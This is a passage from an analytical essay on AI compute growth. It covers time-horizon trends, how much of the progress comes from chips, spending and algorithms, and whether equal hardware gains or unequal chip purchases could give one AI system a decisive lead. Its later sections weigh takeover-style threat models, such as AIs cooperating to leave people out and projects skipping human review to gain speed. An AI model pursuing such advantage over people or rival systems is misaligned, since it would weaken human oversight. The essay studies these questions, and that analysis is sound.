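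Doubling does have a clear meaning for the time horizon, because it is measured in hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of human experts, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

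In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take people that long about half the time. The paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a summary from The Information that gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra. This doubling time is a third-hand figure, but it agrees with the four months or so that others report for recent models.

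*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the idea to a different benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months for models released between June 2023 and February 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. The trend is similar to METR's, but the length of the horizon depends heavily on the tasks used. On this benchmark o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more compute on each answer, has a horizon of nearly 12 hours, more than six times METR's figure for o3.

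METR has been open about this. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The confidence intervals were wide, and the trend changed with the mix of tasks. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

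Work inside AI companies gives lower figures. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap is expected, because METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the code, and a specialist may need only a tenth as long. But a factor of ten does not explain the whole gap.

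Naam also argues that the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI is growing much more slowly than in the forecasts. Yet according to OpenAI, between March and October 2026 success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Both claims can be right. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two points for each month puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points are too few for a reliable fit, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. But it is plausible that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

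### How much of the growth comes from chips?

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. By comparison, performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and training compute, helped by much larger budgets, has grown fivefold. The time horizon has therefore recently grown faster than every hardware measure given so far, although its older trend of doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, was slower than the growth of training compute.

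Budgets and methods were growing at the same time as chip performance, so we can't conclude that each doubling of chip performance causes five or six doublings of the horizon. Because growth rates multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms. Price-performance growth by a factor of 1.49 then accounts for about 24 percent of the growth in training compute, and spending growth by a factor of 3.5 accounts for about 76 percent.

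Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from less compute, adds to the growth from chips and spending. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. If that pace still holds, chips account for about 15 percent of the combined growth, algorithms for just under 40 percent, and spending for the rest. Across the range of the estimate, the chips' share is between 12 and 18 percent.

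These shares are rough. The estimate of algorithmic progress covers pre-training and leaves out most of what reinforcement learning has added since. The categories also overlap, because researchers use chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Cheaper hardware therefore probably accounts for some of the progress attributed here to algorithms.

The newest estimates cover only the recent acceleration in AI progress. METR examined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80 percent of the acceleration could come from greater use of AI in research and development.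 If so, most of the recent acceleration has little to do with better chips.

There are two reasons for caution. First, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Second, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that developers' faster-growing spending on compute and similar inputs can probably explain much of the speed-up, though they do not settle how much AI itself contributed.

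In an OpenAI staff survey, researchers said how much of their team's compute they would trade to keep their frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent. A team that considers 70 percent of its compute with agents as good as 100 percent without them is treating the agents as equivalent to 1.43 times as much compute, or about half a doubling. That is a modest figure from people who use the agents every day, though it reflects their opinion rather than measured output. At list prices, the median researcher's usage was $2,400 a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. No chip improves that fast, so nearly all of such a rise must come from higher spending.

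### Felten's objection

In January 2018 Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued more broadly against measuring progress by doublings of computing power in a series of posts for CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He noted that computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year for several decades, a ten-billion-fold improvement, but that people had not become ten billion times happier. People do not value computing for its own sake, he wrote, and efforts to turn it into things they do value, such as health, seem to run into sharply diminishing returns.

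His example from AI was chess. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score 64 percent in a match. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for more than thirty years, in nearly a straight line, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If hardware doubled every 18 months, each doubling came with a gain of about 75 points. A program with that advantage over its predecessor would score about 61 percent against it, and better algorithms account for part of the advantage.

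Felten suggested that designing better machines might be like chess. If intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log(I), then after time T it reaches about T log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He said that believers in an intelligence explosion had to explain why machine design does not work this way, though he did not claim to know that it does.

Readers objected that the straight line was a product of the scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that raising a constant to the power of the Elo rating gives a new scale, which he called ExpElo, that predicts exactly the same results but on which progress is exponential. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. One commenter replied that chess results only rank players, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary.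 Felten said this was arguably correct for chess, but he thought error rates were a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition.

The concession also matters for current evidence. Under Naam's rule of thumb, ECI points relate to time horizons much as Elo relates to ExpElo. Each time the points rise by a fixed amount, the hours double. Progress across the same models therefore looks steady on a graph of points and explosive on a graph of hours, and neither graph alone can show how much that progress is worth.

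The best reply to Felten starts from his own model of value in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, where a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. A system with error rate e is then worth R − e(R − W) per decision on average. As long as people make fewer errors than the AI, they keep the job and the AI adds nothing. Once its error rate drops below theirs, value climbs quickly and then levels off near R, so most of the benefit arrives soon after the AI overtakes people.

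Felten took the levelling-off as evidence against an explosion. Commenters pointed out that a sudden step is already a large change, and that a general technology might make such a step in many fields. One added that a machine that has levelled off can be copied without limit, so progress can continue through more copies after quality stops improving. Felten answered that an endless supply of near-perfect chess programs makes very little difference to human life. That is true of chess, but the argument is much less convincing for chip design or medical research, where people want far more good work than they can get.

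The reply is right that a sharp change could follow decades of diminishing returns, but this would require AI to reach human level in many valuable tasks at about the same time. OpenAI's agents monitor a training run successfully about four times in five and write working inference code one time in four, so even within a single company's research, AI seems likely to reach human level in different tasks months or years apart.

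## What changes if every computer improves at the same rate?

If an AI's capability doubled whenever its hardware doubled, its rivals' capability would double too, because they buy the same chips. A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raised a version of this objection in 2014, saying that it was reasonable to expect fast hardware growth to continue, but that it would benefit every other software project as much as AI. The objection is even stronger when we compare one AI with another, since both run on the same kinds of chip.

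### One system's share

Suppose one system has 10 units of compute and everyone else has 90 between them, and then all hardware doubles several times.

| | One system | Everyone else | Difference | The system's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 80 | 10 percent |
| After one doubling | 20 | 180 | 160 | 10 percent |
| After five doublings | 320 | 2,880 | 2,560 | 10 percent |

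The rest of the world's absolute lead over the one AI grows from 80 units to 160 and then to 2,560. If a growing absolute lead were enough to show that hardware growth helps whoever is ahead, this example would show it helping the rest of the world.

If the system has *a* units, the others have *b*, and all hardware improves by a factor *g*, then:

share = ga / (ga + gb) = a / (a + b)

The factor *g* cancels whatever its size, so the system's share stays the same however fast hardware improves. To match everyone else combined, the system would need a ninefold gain that nobody else received. That is a little over three doublings, or more than five years of progress in price-performance at the recent rate of 1.7 years per doubling.

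The system's relative position also depends on how the other 90 units are divided, and doubling everyone's units leaves that position unchanged. If a single rival owns all 90, the system is far behind. If ninety rivals own one unit each, the system is ten times as large as any of them, though they would outweigh it if they joined forces.

When all hardware improves faster, the leader's lead time shrinks. If A has twice as much compute as B, B needs 1.7 years to reach A's present level when hardware doubles every 1.7 years, but would need only six months if it doubled every six months.

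This assumes that only the ratio between the parties' resources matters. The factor *g* may not cancel if the outcome depends on reaching a fixed threshold, or on something that doesn't improve with the chips.

### When everything speeds up together

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds living inside a simulated world. He argues that if the computer's owners use extra computing power to speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice only by looking outside, as in Yudkowsky's upgrade scenario. People there would seem slower, "but not dumber".

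If the owners instead use the extra power to add inhabitants, each mind thinks no faster. The larger society might produce more inventions per year, but Hutter doubted that it would necessarily be more intelligent as a whole, since he saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the same point more generally in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the effects of faster computing: "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change". He explains that speeding up means either that more events of one kind happen relative to others, or that one event now happens before another that it used to follow. A thermostat or any other controller can lose track of what it controls if only the controlled system speeds up, but nothing changes if both speed up equally.

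Hutter also considered what happens when only an agent or only its surroundings speed up. An agent whose surroundings speed up gets more information for each decision but has less time to think. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but has less new information to work with. Two competing AIs are part of each other's surroundings, so if both moved to faster chips, neither would have more time to think about the other's moves. Both would have more time to think about laboratories, factories, human customers and other parts of the world that new chips don't speed up.

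Equal growth doesn't remove an existing lead, and in some contests a small lead is enough to win everything. In high-speed stock trading, the firm whose order arrives first gets the better place in the queue. A firm that reacts in 4 milliseconds beats one that reacts in 5, and still does after both halve their times. Sandberg reports claims that a one-millisecond advantage is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Hutter speculated that a tiny difference in ability might also decide which extremely intelligent agents survive, though he admitted that his comparison with split-second finishes in sport was weak. In such contests the leader wins because it was already ahead, and would have won without any improvement in hardware.

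### Twice the compute in a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much it helps to have more compute than an opponent. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves entirely by playing against itself, helped by a search through possible moves.

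Jones varied the compute by changing the size of the networks and the length of training. He saved 2,800 versions of the programs during training and had them play about 700 million games. Each pair played 1,024 games, with each program playing black in half of them. He converted the results into Elo ratings and set the scale by playing the best programs against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9.

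Over most of the range, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarised this by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. (The fitted slope implies 70 percent.)

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They also pointed out that playing strength, measured on a scale like Felten's ExpElo, rises as a power of compute. With Jones's slope, the chance that a player with compute C₁ beats one with C₂ is:

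P = C₁^1.25 / (C₁^1.25 + C₂^1.25)

If both players double their compute, the factor 2^1.25 appears in every term and cancels, so Jones's slope implies that the odds stay the same. Jones did not discuss equal doublings.

Jones noticed that his result resembled a simple game that Paul Christiano had pointed out to him. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning is exactly its share of all the numbers drawn. A system with 10 units wins 10 percent of the time against a rival with 90, or about 6 percent of the time with Jones's steeper slope. Neither percentage changes when everyone's hardware doubles.

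The rule fails when the programs have very little compute, because they play almost at random and a small increase doesn't help. It also fails once both have enough compute to play perfectly. Suppose compute starts to help above 1 unit and play becomes perfect at 1,024, and A always has twice as much as B. When A has 1 unit and B has half a unit, they are evenly matched. After both double their compute, A wins about 70 percent of the games, and it keeps that advantage until it has 1,024 units and B has 512. After the next doubling, both play perfectly and are evenly matched again.

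An equal improvement in every computer can therefore help the leader near the bottom of the range and its rival near the top. In Hex the middle stretch is longer on larger boards, because each step up in board size adds about 500 Elo points to the gap between random and perfect play. Scientific research and war are much harder than Hex, so their middle stretch might be very long, but nobody has shown that they follow the same curve.

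Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a program had learned some key insight. He found none, though he said this might be because the rules of Hex are so simple. If there were a jump, and both players' hardware doubled at the same rate, the better-equipped player would reach it first and have a large advantage until the other caught up.

Compute used during training could also partly replace compute used during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute a program needed to play equally well to about one fifteenth. A rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute could therefore match the leader by using about fifteen times as much compute during the game. This gives followers another way to catch up if they have enough chips.

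The evidence is good for these games, but it supports the equal-improvement reply partly because all of Jones's players used the same learning method under the same rules. The experiment therefore could not reveal an advantage from a better method.

### People stay at the same speed

People are the clearest exception to equal improvement. Bostrom and later Salamon (2011) of the Singularity Institute pointed out that human brains don't get faster.

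Suppose AI A works at 1.2 times human speed and AI B at human speed. After hardware speed doubles five times, A works at 38.4 times human speed and B at 32 times. Both are now far faster than people, but A is still only 20 percent faster than B. An AI's growing speed advantage over its makers therefore doesn't show that it is pulling ahead of other AIs.

The gap between machines and people could become enormous. Sandberg fitted curves that eventually level off to the history of operations per second per dollar. Even with this pessimistic assumption, he found a 95 percent probability that the measure would improve at least 100,000-fold. But these curves only extrapolate past data. If the energy floor for silicon circuits mentioned earlier is right, chip makers would have to find another technology to approach that figure at an affordable electricity cost.

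Hutter suggested that people watching from outside might at first be able to record what the software minds were doing and study it in slow motion, but would fall further and further behind. He called the change an *inward* explosion if a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, and an *outward* one if ever more matter becomes computers. He thought the outward kind threatened people more, because the expanding machines would compete with them for resources. By this reasoning, having more chips is more dangerous to people than having faster ones.

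Hardware improvements give AIs an advantage over people, because human brains do not improve with them. But all AIs share this advantage, as do the people who control them, so we can't infer from it which AI will come out ahead, or whether any will. Ten AIs that are each a thousand times faster than people might keep one another in check, or they might cooperate and leave people out.

People who use AI also gain from faster hardware, except in the parts of the work they do themselves. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the speed of an interaction. His example is drone pilots, who become the slowest part of the system as the machines get faster but still need time to make moral judgments.

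An equal gain in computer speed can favour one party if the other spends more time on work that computers don't speed up. Suppose two projects each need eight hours of computing for a job, and project A also spends two hours on human review. A takes ten hours and B takes eight, so B is 1.25 times as fast. After computer speed doubles five times for both, the computing takes 15 minutes. A now needs 2 hours 15 minutes and B needs 15 minutes, so B is nine times as fast.

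B gets its advantage by skipping review, and faster hardware makes skipping it more valuable. A rule requiring both projects to keep the review would remove that advantage. Sandberg points out that financial regulators can do something similar by imposing delays on trading. But he warns that automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when they detect certain conditions, can miss anything their designers did not foresee.

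### When only one party has the program

Another exception is when everyone has the hardware but only one party knows how to run an advanced AI on it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg discuss earlier writers' argument that cheap hardware with more processing power than the human brain would lead to human-level AI before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's blog post about their conference talk, explains why it matters whether the hardware or the software arrives last.

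If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. They then have little hardware left for more copies, so the pace of hardware improvement limits the AI's early growth. If software is the bottleneck, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find those ideas, ordinary machines may be able to run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. This is the hardware overhang described earlier. The talk concluded that an early breakthrough would probably be gradual and a late one sudden.

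As evidence for a software bottleneck, Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists twentyfold, but AI had not improved as dramatically. Some research has to happen in sequence because scientists need the results of one experiment to design the next. He thought 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten.

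An overhang, in which hardware improves for years before a program is invented, lets the inventor run more copies at the start but doesn't change its share of the world's hardware. Suppose one copy of a new program needs one unit of compute and its inventor has 10 of the world's 100 units. The inventor can run 10 copies. If the discovery comes five hardware doublings later, the inventor can run 320 copies but still has 10 percent of the hardware. In both cases the inventor has every copy in the world, because nobody else can run the program.

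The inventor's lead over other developers comes entirely from the program. Hardware determines how much the inventor can do with it before others catch up. If they take six months, the inventor gets 5 copy-years of work in the early case and 160 in the late one. A lead of the same length is therefore worth much more after a long period of hardware growth, especially for work the copies can do separately. Sandberg expected strong first-mover advantages in the sudden case and warned that they would tempt developers to neglect safety.

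Hardware growth shared by everyone makes less difference if rivals have a weaker program than if they have none. If the inventor has 10 units of compute against its rivals' 90, but gets three times as much work from each unit, its 10 units do as much work as 30 of theirs. After everyone's hardware doubles, the comparison goes from 30 against 90 to 60 against 180, which is the same ratio.

If all the rivals get the same program, the inventor's share of the copies falls from 100 percent to 10 percent. A rival that steals the finished model can start running it almost at once, while one that only learns the method has to train its own. In either case the inventor may end up behind. If one rival owns 40 of the 100 units, it can run four times as many copies as the inventor. The inventor could still have a lasting advantage, but it would have to come from the money, discoveries or power gained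 during its months alone, since the hardware would now work just as well for everyone.

A huge stock of suitable but unused hardware seems unlikely today, since developers already buy as many AI chips as they can afford. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a smaller overhang appears when training ends. By Ostrovsky's figures, a frontier training run uses as many operations as a trillion replies. If the run takes three months, the same chips could in principle produce about 130,000 replies a second afterwards, though limits on memory speed would lower this figure. Any developer with a comparable cluster and model has the same capacity.

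### Attack and defence

Equal growth can also change the outcome of a conflict in which the two sides have different tasks. Writers on military strategy often describe the balance between attack and defence as a ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, noticed that this definition assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. The equal-improvement reply makes the same assumption.

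Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then both at the Future of Humanity Institute, tested it with simple models of two kinds of attack. The first concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has N flaws. An attacker with effort A finds A of them on average, and a defender with effort D finds D, up to a maximum of N. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

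zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed a given one. Doubling both sides' efforts gives the attacker more to exploit when both are doing very little, because they rarely find the same flaws. Once both are doing a great deal, the defender has found nearly every flaw and the attacker has almost none left to exploit.

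Their second model concerns an invasion along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and has to spread its troops evenly, while the attacker can concentrate its own. When both armies are small, the attacker can overwhelm a few thinly held points. As they grow, the defender becomes able to hold the whole front strongly, and the attacker can usefully crowd only so many troops into one place.

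The table applies these formulas to a series of equal doublings. In the first cyber case, both sides start with 1 unit of effort and the system has 10 flaws. In the second, the attacker starts with 1 unit, the defender with 9, and there are 100 flaws. In the invasion, both armies start with 1 unit, which is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. The front has 10 points, and the attacker must outnumber the defender by more than two to one to break through at any of them.

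| Equal doublings so far | Zero days, equal effort | Zero days, attacker has a tenth of all effort | Force that breaks through the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.64 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.56 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column matters most for the share argument. The attacker has 10 percent of all effort throughout, yet after two doublings it has almost three times as many usable flaws as at the start, and after two more it has none. We could not have predicted either change from its share alone.

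Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that better automated tools for finding flaws would have the same effect as both sides putting in more effort. AI that helps everyone search for flaws could therefore help attackers first and defenders later. But their model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. If programmers add flaws faster than the defender can find them, the later stage that favours the defender may never arrive. Garfinkel and Dafoe also thought that missile defence was unlikely to follow this pattern, though defence against drone swarms might.

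When every computer improves at the same rate, that growth determines whether attackers or defenders benefit. In practice, most powerful parties both attack and defend, so a period that favours attack makes all of them more dangerous and more vulnerable. Such a period could reward whoever strikes first, but Garfinkel and Dafoe treated that as a separate question and left it out of their models. A few more usable software flaws also would not come close to giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

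### Old systems stay in use

The reply assumes that everyone's computers improve together, but people replace them at different times. Suppose a company steadily replaces its chips as each one turns five years old. At the recent pace of improvement, its hardware delivers on average about 43 percent as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the newest chips. A newcomer that spends the same amount on new chips today gets about 2.3 times as much performance.

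If the company keeps to its schedule and the pace of improvement doesn't change, its average performance stays at 43 percent of the newest chips'. A system that nobody upgrades keeps falling further behind, and the newest chips would deliver seven times its performance per dollar after five years and about 54 times after ten. Sandberg expects old systems to do badly wherever the fastest competitor takes everything, and he expects owners who can't afford new ones to fall further behind. In this case the advantage comes from newer equipment or more money to replace it, though the size of the gap depends on how fast chips improve.

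Some targets can't improve. When someone encrypts a file, they choose the length of the key once, and everyone's computers then get better at breaking the encryption. Careful users choose a key long enough to withstand the computers they expect in the future. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a software flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the flaw remains open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the repair. Faster chips make these old targets easier for any attacker, so an AI gains an advantage over other attackers only if it reaches them first.

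The delay in replacing hardware can also work against whoever is ahead. Sandberg mentions a 1999 calculation by Gottbrath and colleagues, which showed that a long computation can finish sooner if it starts later on better computers. Suppose a job would take ten years on today's chips, and chips of the same price double in performance every 1.7 years. A project that starts now and never upgrades finishes in ten years, while one that waits about three and a half years and then buys new chips finishes in about 5.9 years, including the wait.

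## Who gets the additional hardware?

Better chips for everyone leave each party's share unchanged only if all parties also add chips at the same rate. Suppose everyone's chips improve by a factor *g* each year, while system A multiplies its number of chips by *m* and its rivals multiply theirs by *n*. After *t* years:

A's compute / rivals' compute = starting ratio × (m/n)^t

The improvement in chips cancels out again. The difference in how many chips each side buys does not, and it compounds every year.

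### The same chips in different quantities

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the growth in AI supercomputer performance came from better chips and how much from more chips. It uses public information on about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as groups of AI chips on one campus with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest such system at the time. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran, performance grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

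About half of the growth therefore came from buying more chips. Even the other half, which came from better chips, was not available to everyone in practice. The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general grew only by a factor of about 1.38 a year, and Pilz and colleagues think the leading systems improved faster because their owners bought the best chips rather than average ones.

The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while that of the leading government and university systems grew by a factor of 1.9. The ratio of company to public-sector performance therefore grew by a factor of 1.42 a year, or 5.8 over five years. Both could buy the same chips. If better chips contributed a factor of 1.6 a year to each, the companies increased their number of chips by about 69 percent a year and the public sector by about 19 percent.

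In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a public system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The largest public system then had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. Taking the extremes of both confidence intervals, the gap could widen by a factor of about 2 to 20 over five years. The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it probably covers governments better than companies, because governments publish more.

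### Who owns AI compute

The most complete ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then estimates each buyer's share from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It converts the chips into H100 equivalents by their peak speed at 8-bit precision. The latest figures are for the end of 2025.

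A region's share of the hardware depends on whether it is measured by ownership, location or power use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at about 5 percent and China's at about 11 percent when measured by power.

| Party | Share of AI compute | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25 percent | ownership, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
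| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together | 71 percent | ownership, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese companies | just over 5 percent | ownership, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| United States | about 75 percent | location, sample of March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| China | about 15 percent | location, sample of March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |

The five American companies had 63 percent in early 2024, so Epoch AI's figures show ownership becoming more concentrated while chips improved for everyone.

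The estimates for China differ partly because Chinese companies use less efficient chips. If they have 11.5 percent of the world's AI power capacity but only 5 percent of its computing power, they get about 40 percent as much computation per watt as everyone else. Epoch AI's figure also leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may involve more than 100,000 chips a year, but the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones is millions of chips.

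### How much of it serves one model

Ownership is a poor measure of how much compute any one AI has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google rents out much of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading American developers use, regardless of who owns it. It relies on disclosed power capacity where possible, and otherwise on financial filings and analysts' estimates.

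| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of world compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 percent |

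The last column gives shares of an estimated 16 million H100 equivalents running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gets that total by assuming that new chips take three months to come into use. With a six-month delay, the total would be 12 million, and the five developers together would use about half of it instead of 38 percent. Much of the remaining compute is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller companies' models or run other kinds of AI.

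A company can own far more hardware than its AI developers get to use. Google had about 4 million H100 equivalents in operation, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its search and advertising systems need much of the rest. Google DeepMind, which develops its leading models, may have had less compute than OpenAI, which owns hardly any.

A single model gets only a small part of even its developer's compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research, according to Epoch AI. In the earlier figures, final training runs took less than a quarter of spending on research compute. Together, these figures suggest that less than an eighth of OpenAI's compute, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, went to producing finished models. That is around 1.4 percent of the world's supply. This limit is rough because the spending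 figures and chip count do not cover exactly the same period.

A developer could therefore give one model much more compute without buying any hardware. Using half of its chips for a training run instead of an eighth would quadruple the run's compute, as much as two doublings of chip performance would. Similarly, Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. But using more chips for one run would mean giving up experiments or turning away customers whose payments help fund the next chip purchase.

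### Money, and what it costs to borrow

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026, and the world total at almost $1 trillion. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of a leading supercomputer has grown about 1.9-fold each year. At that rate, a buyer who could just afford the leading system one year, and whose budget stayed level, could pay for only about a twenty-fifth of the leading system five years later. The buyer's machine would still improve, because each dollar would buy better chips.

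Money from customers and investors can quickly change how AI companies rank in compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's has tripled. If those rates continued, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's every year, even though both companies can rent the same chips.

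Smaller companies also pay more for capital. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, noted in November 2026 that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were yielding around 15 percent. Anthropic, by contrast, had just raised about $81 billion by selling shares. Its filing listed roughly $895 billion of commitments to buy compute, though some of that compute depends on suppliers who haven't yet found the financing to build it.

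No buyer can increase its share of the world's compute indefinitely. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if the two largest independent developers, with 20 percent between them, kept quadrupling their compute while the world's total kept tripling, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion.

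### Advance orders when supply is short

Buyers who order early can leave little for later buyers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that the memory maker Micron had already signed contracts for more than 75 percent of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year. Coherent, which makes optical parts that connect chips, had sold nearly all of its 2027 capacity, and some customers were reserving supplies for 2028. A newcomer with enough money for a large cluster might still have to wait a year or more for parts.

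Memory is a particular problem because AI chips need a lot of it. The Second Thoughts essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use most of the world's memory-chip capacity in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. That growing share would leave less production for AI to take over from laptops and phones.

A fixed supply also increases the advantage a buyer gains from each purchase. Suppose two companies own no chips, each is due to receive 50, and one orders ten more. If the factory makes ten extra chips to fill the order, the buyer leads by 60 to 50, a ratio of 1.2. If the factory can make only 100 and takes the ten from the rival's delivery, the buyer leads by 60 to 40, a ratio of 1.5.

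Supply may become tighter. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in the world's AI compute, measured by power, will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast depends on how many machines the industry builds and what share of them makes AI chips, so the exact figures are guesswork. But if total supply grew by only a quarter each year, anyone who wanted to increase their compute faster would have to take chips that others would have bought.

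Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several suppliers were planning their expansion around orders from the same few customers, who might not buy enough to justify it all. If he is right, a shortage could turn into a surplus, which would benefit smaller buyers.

### Electricity and building time

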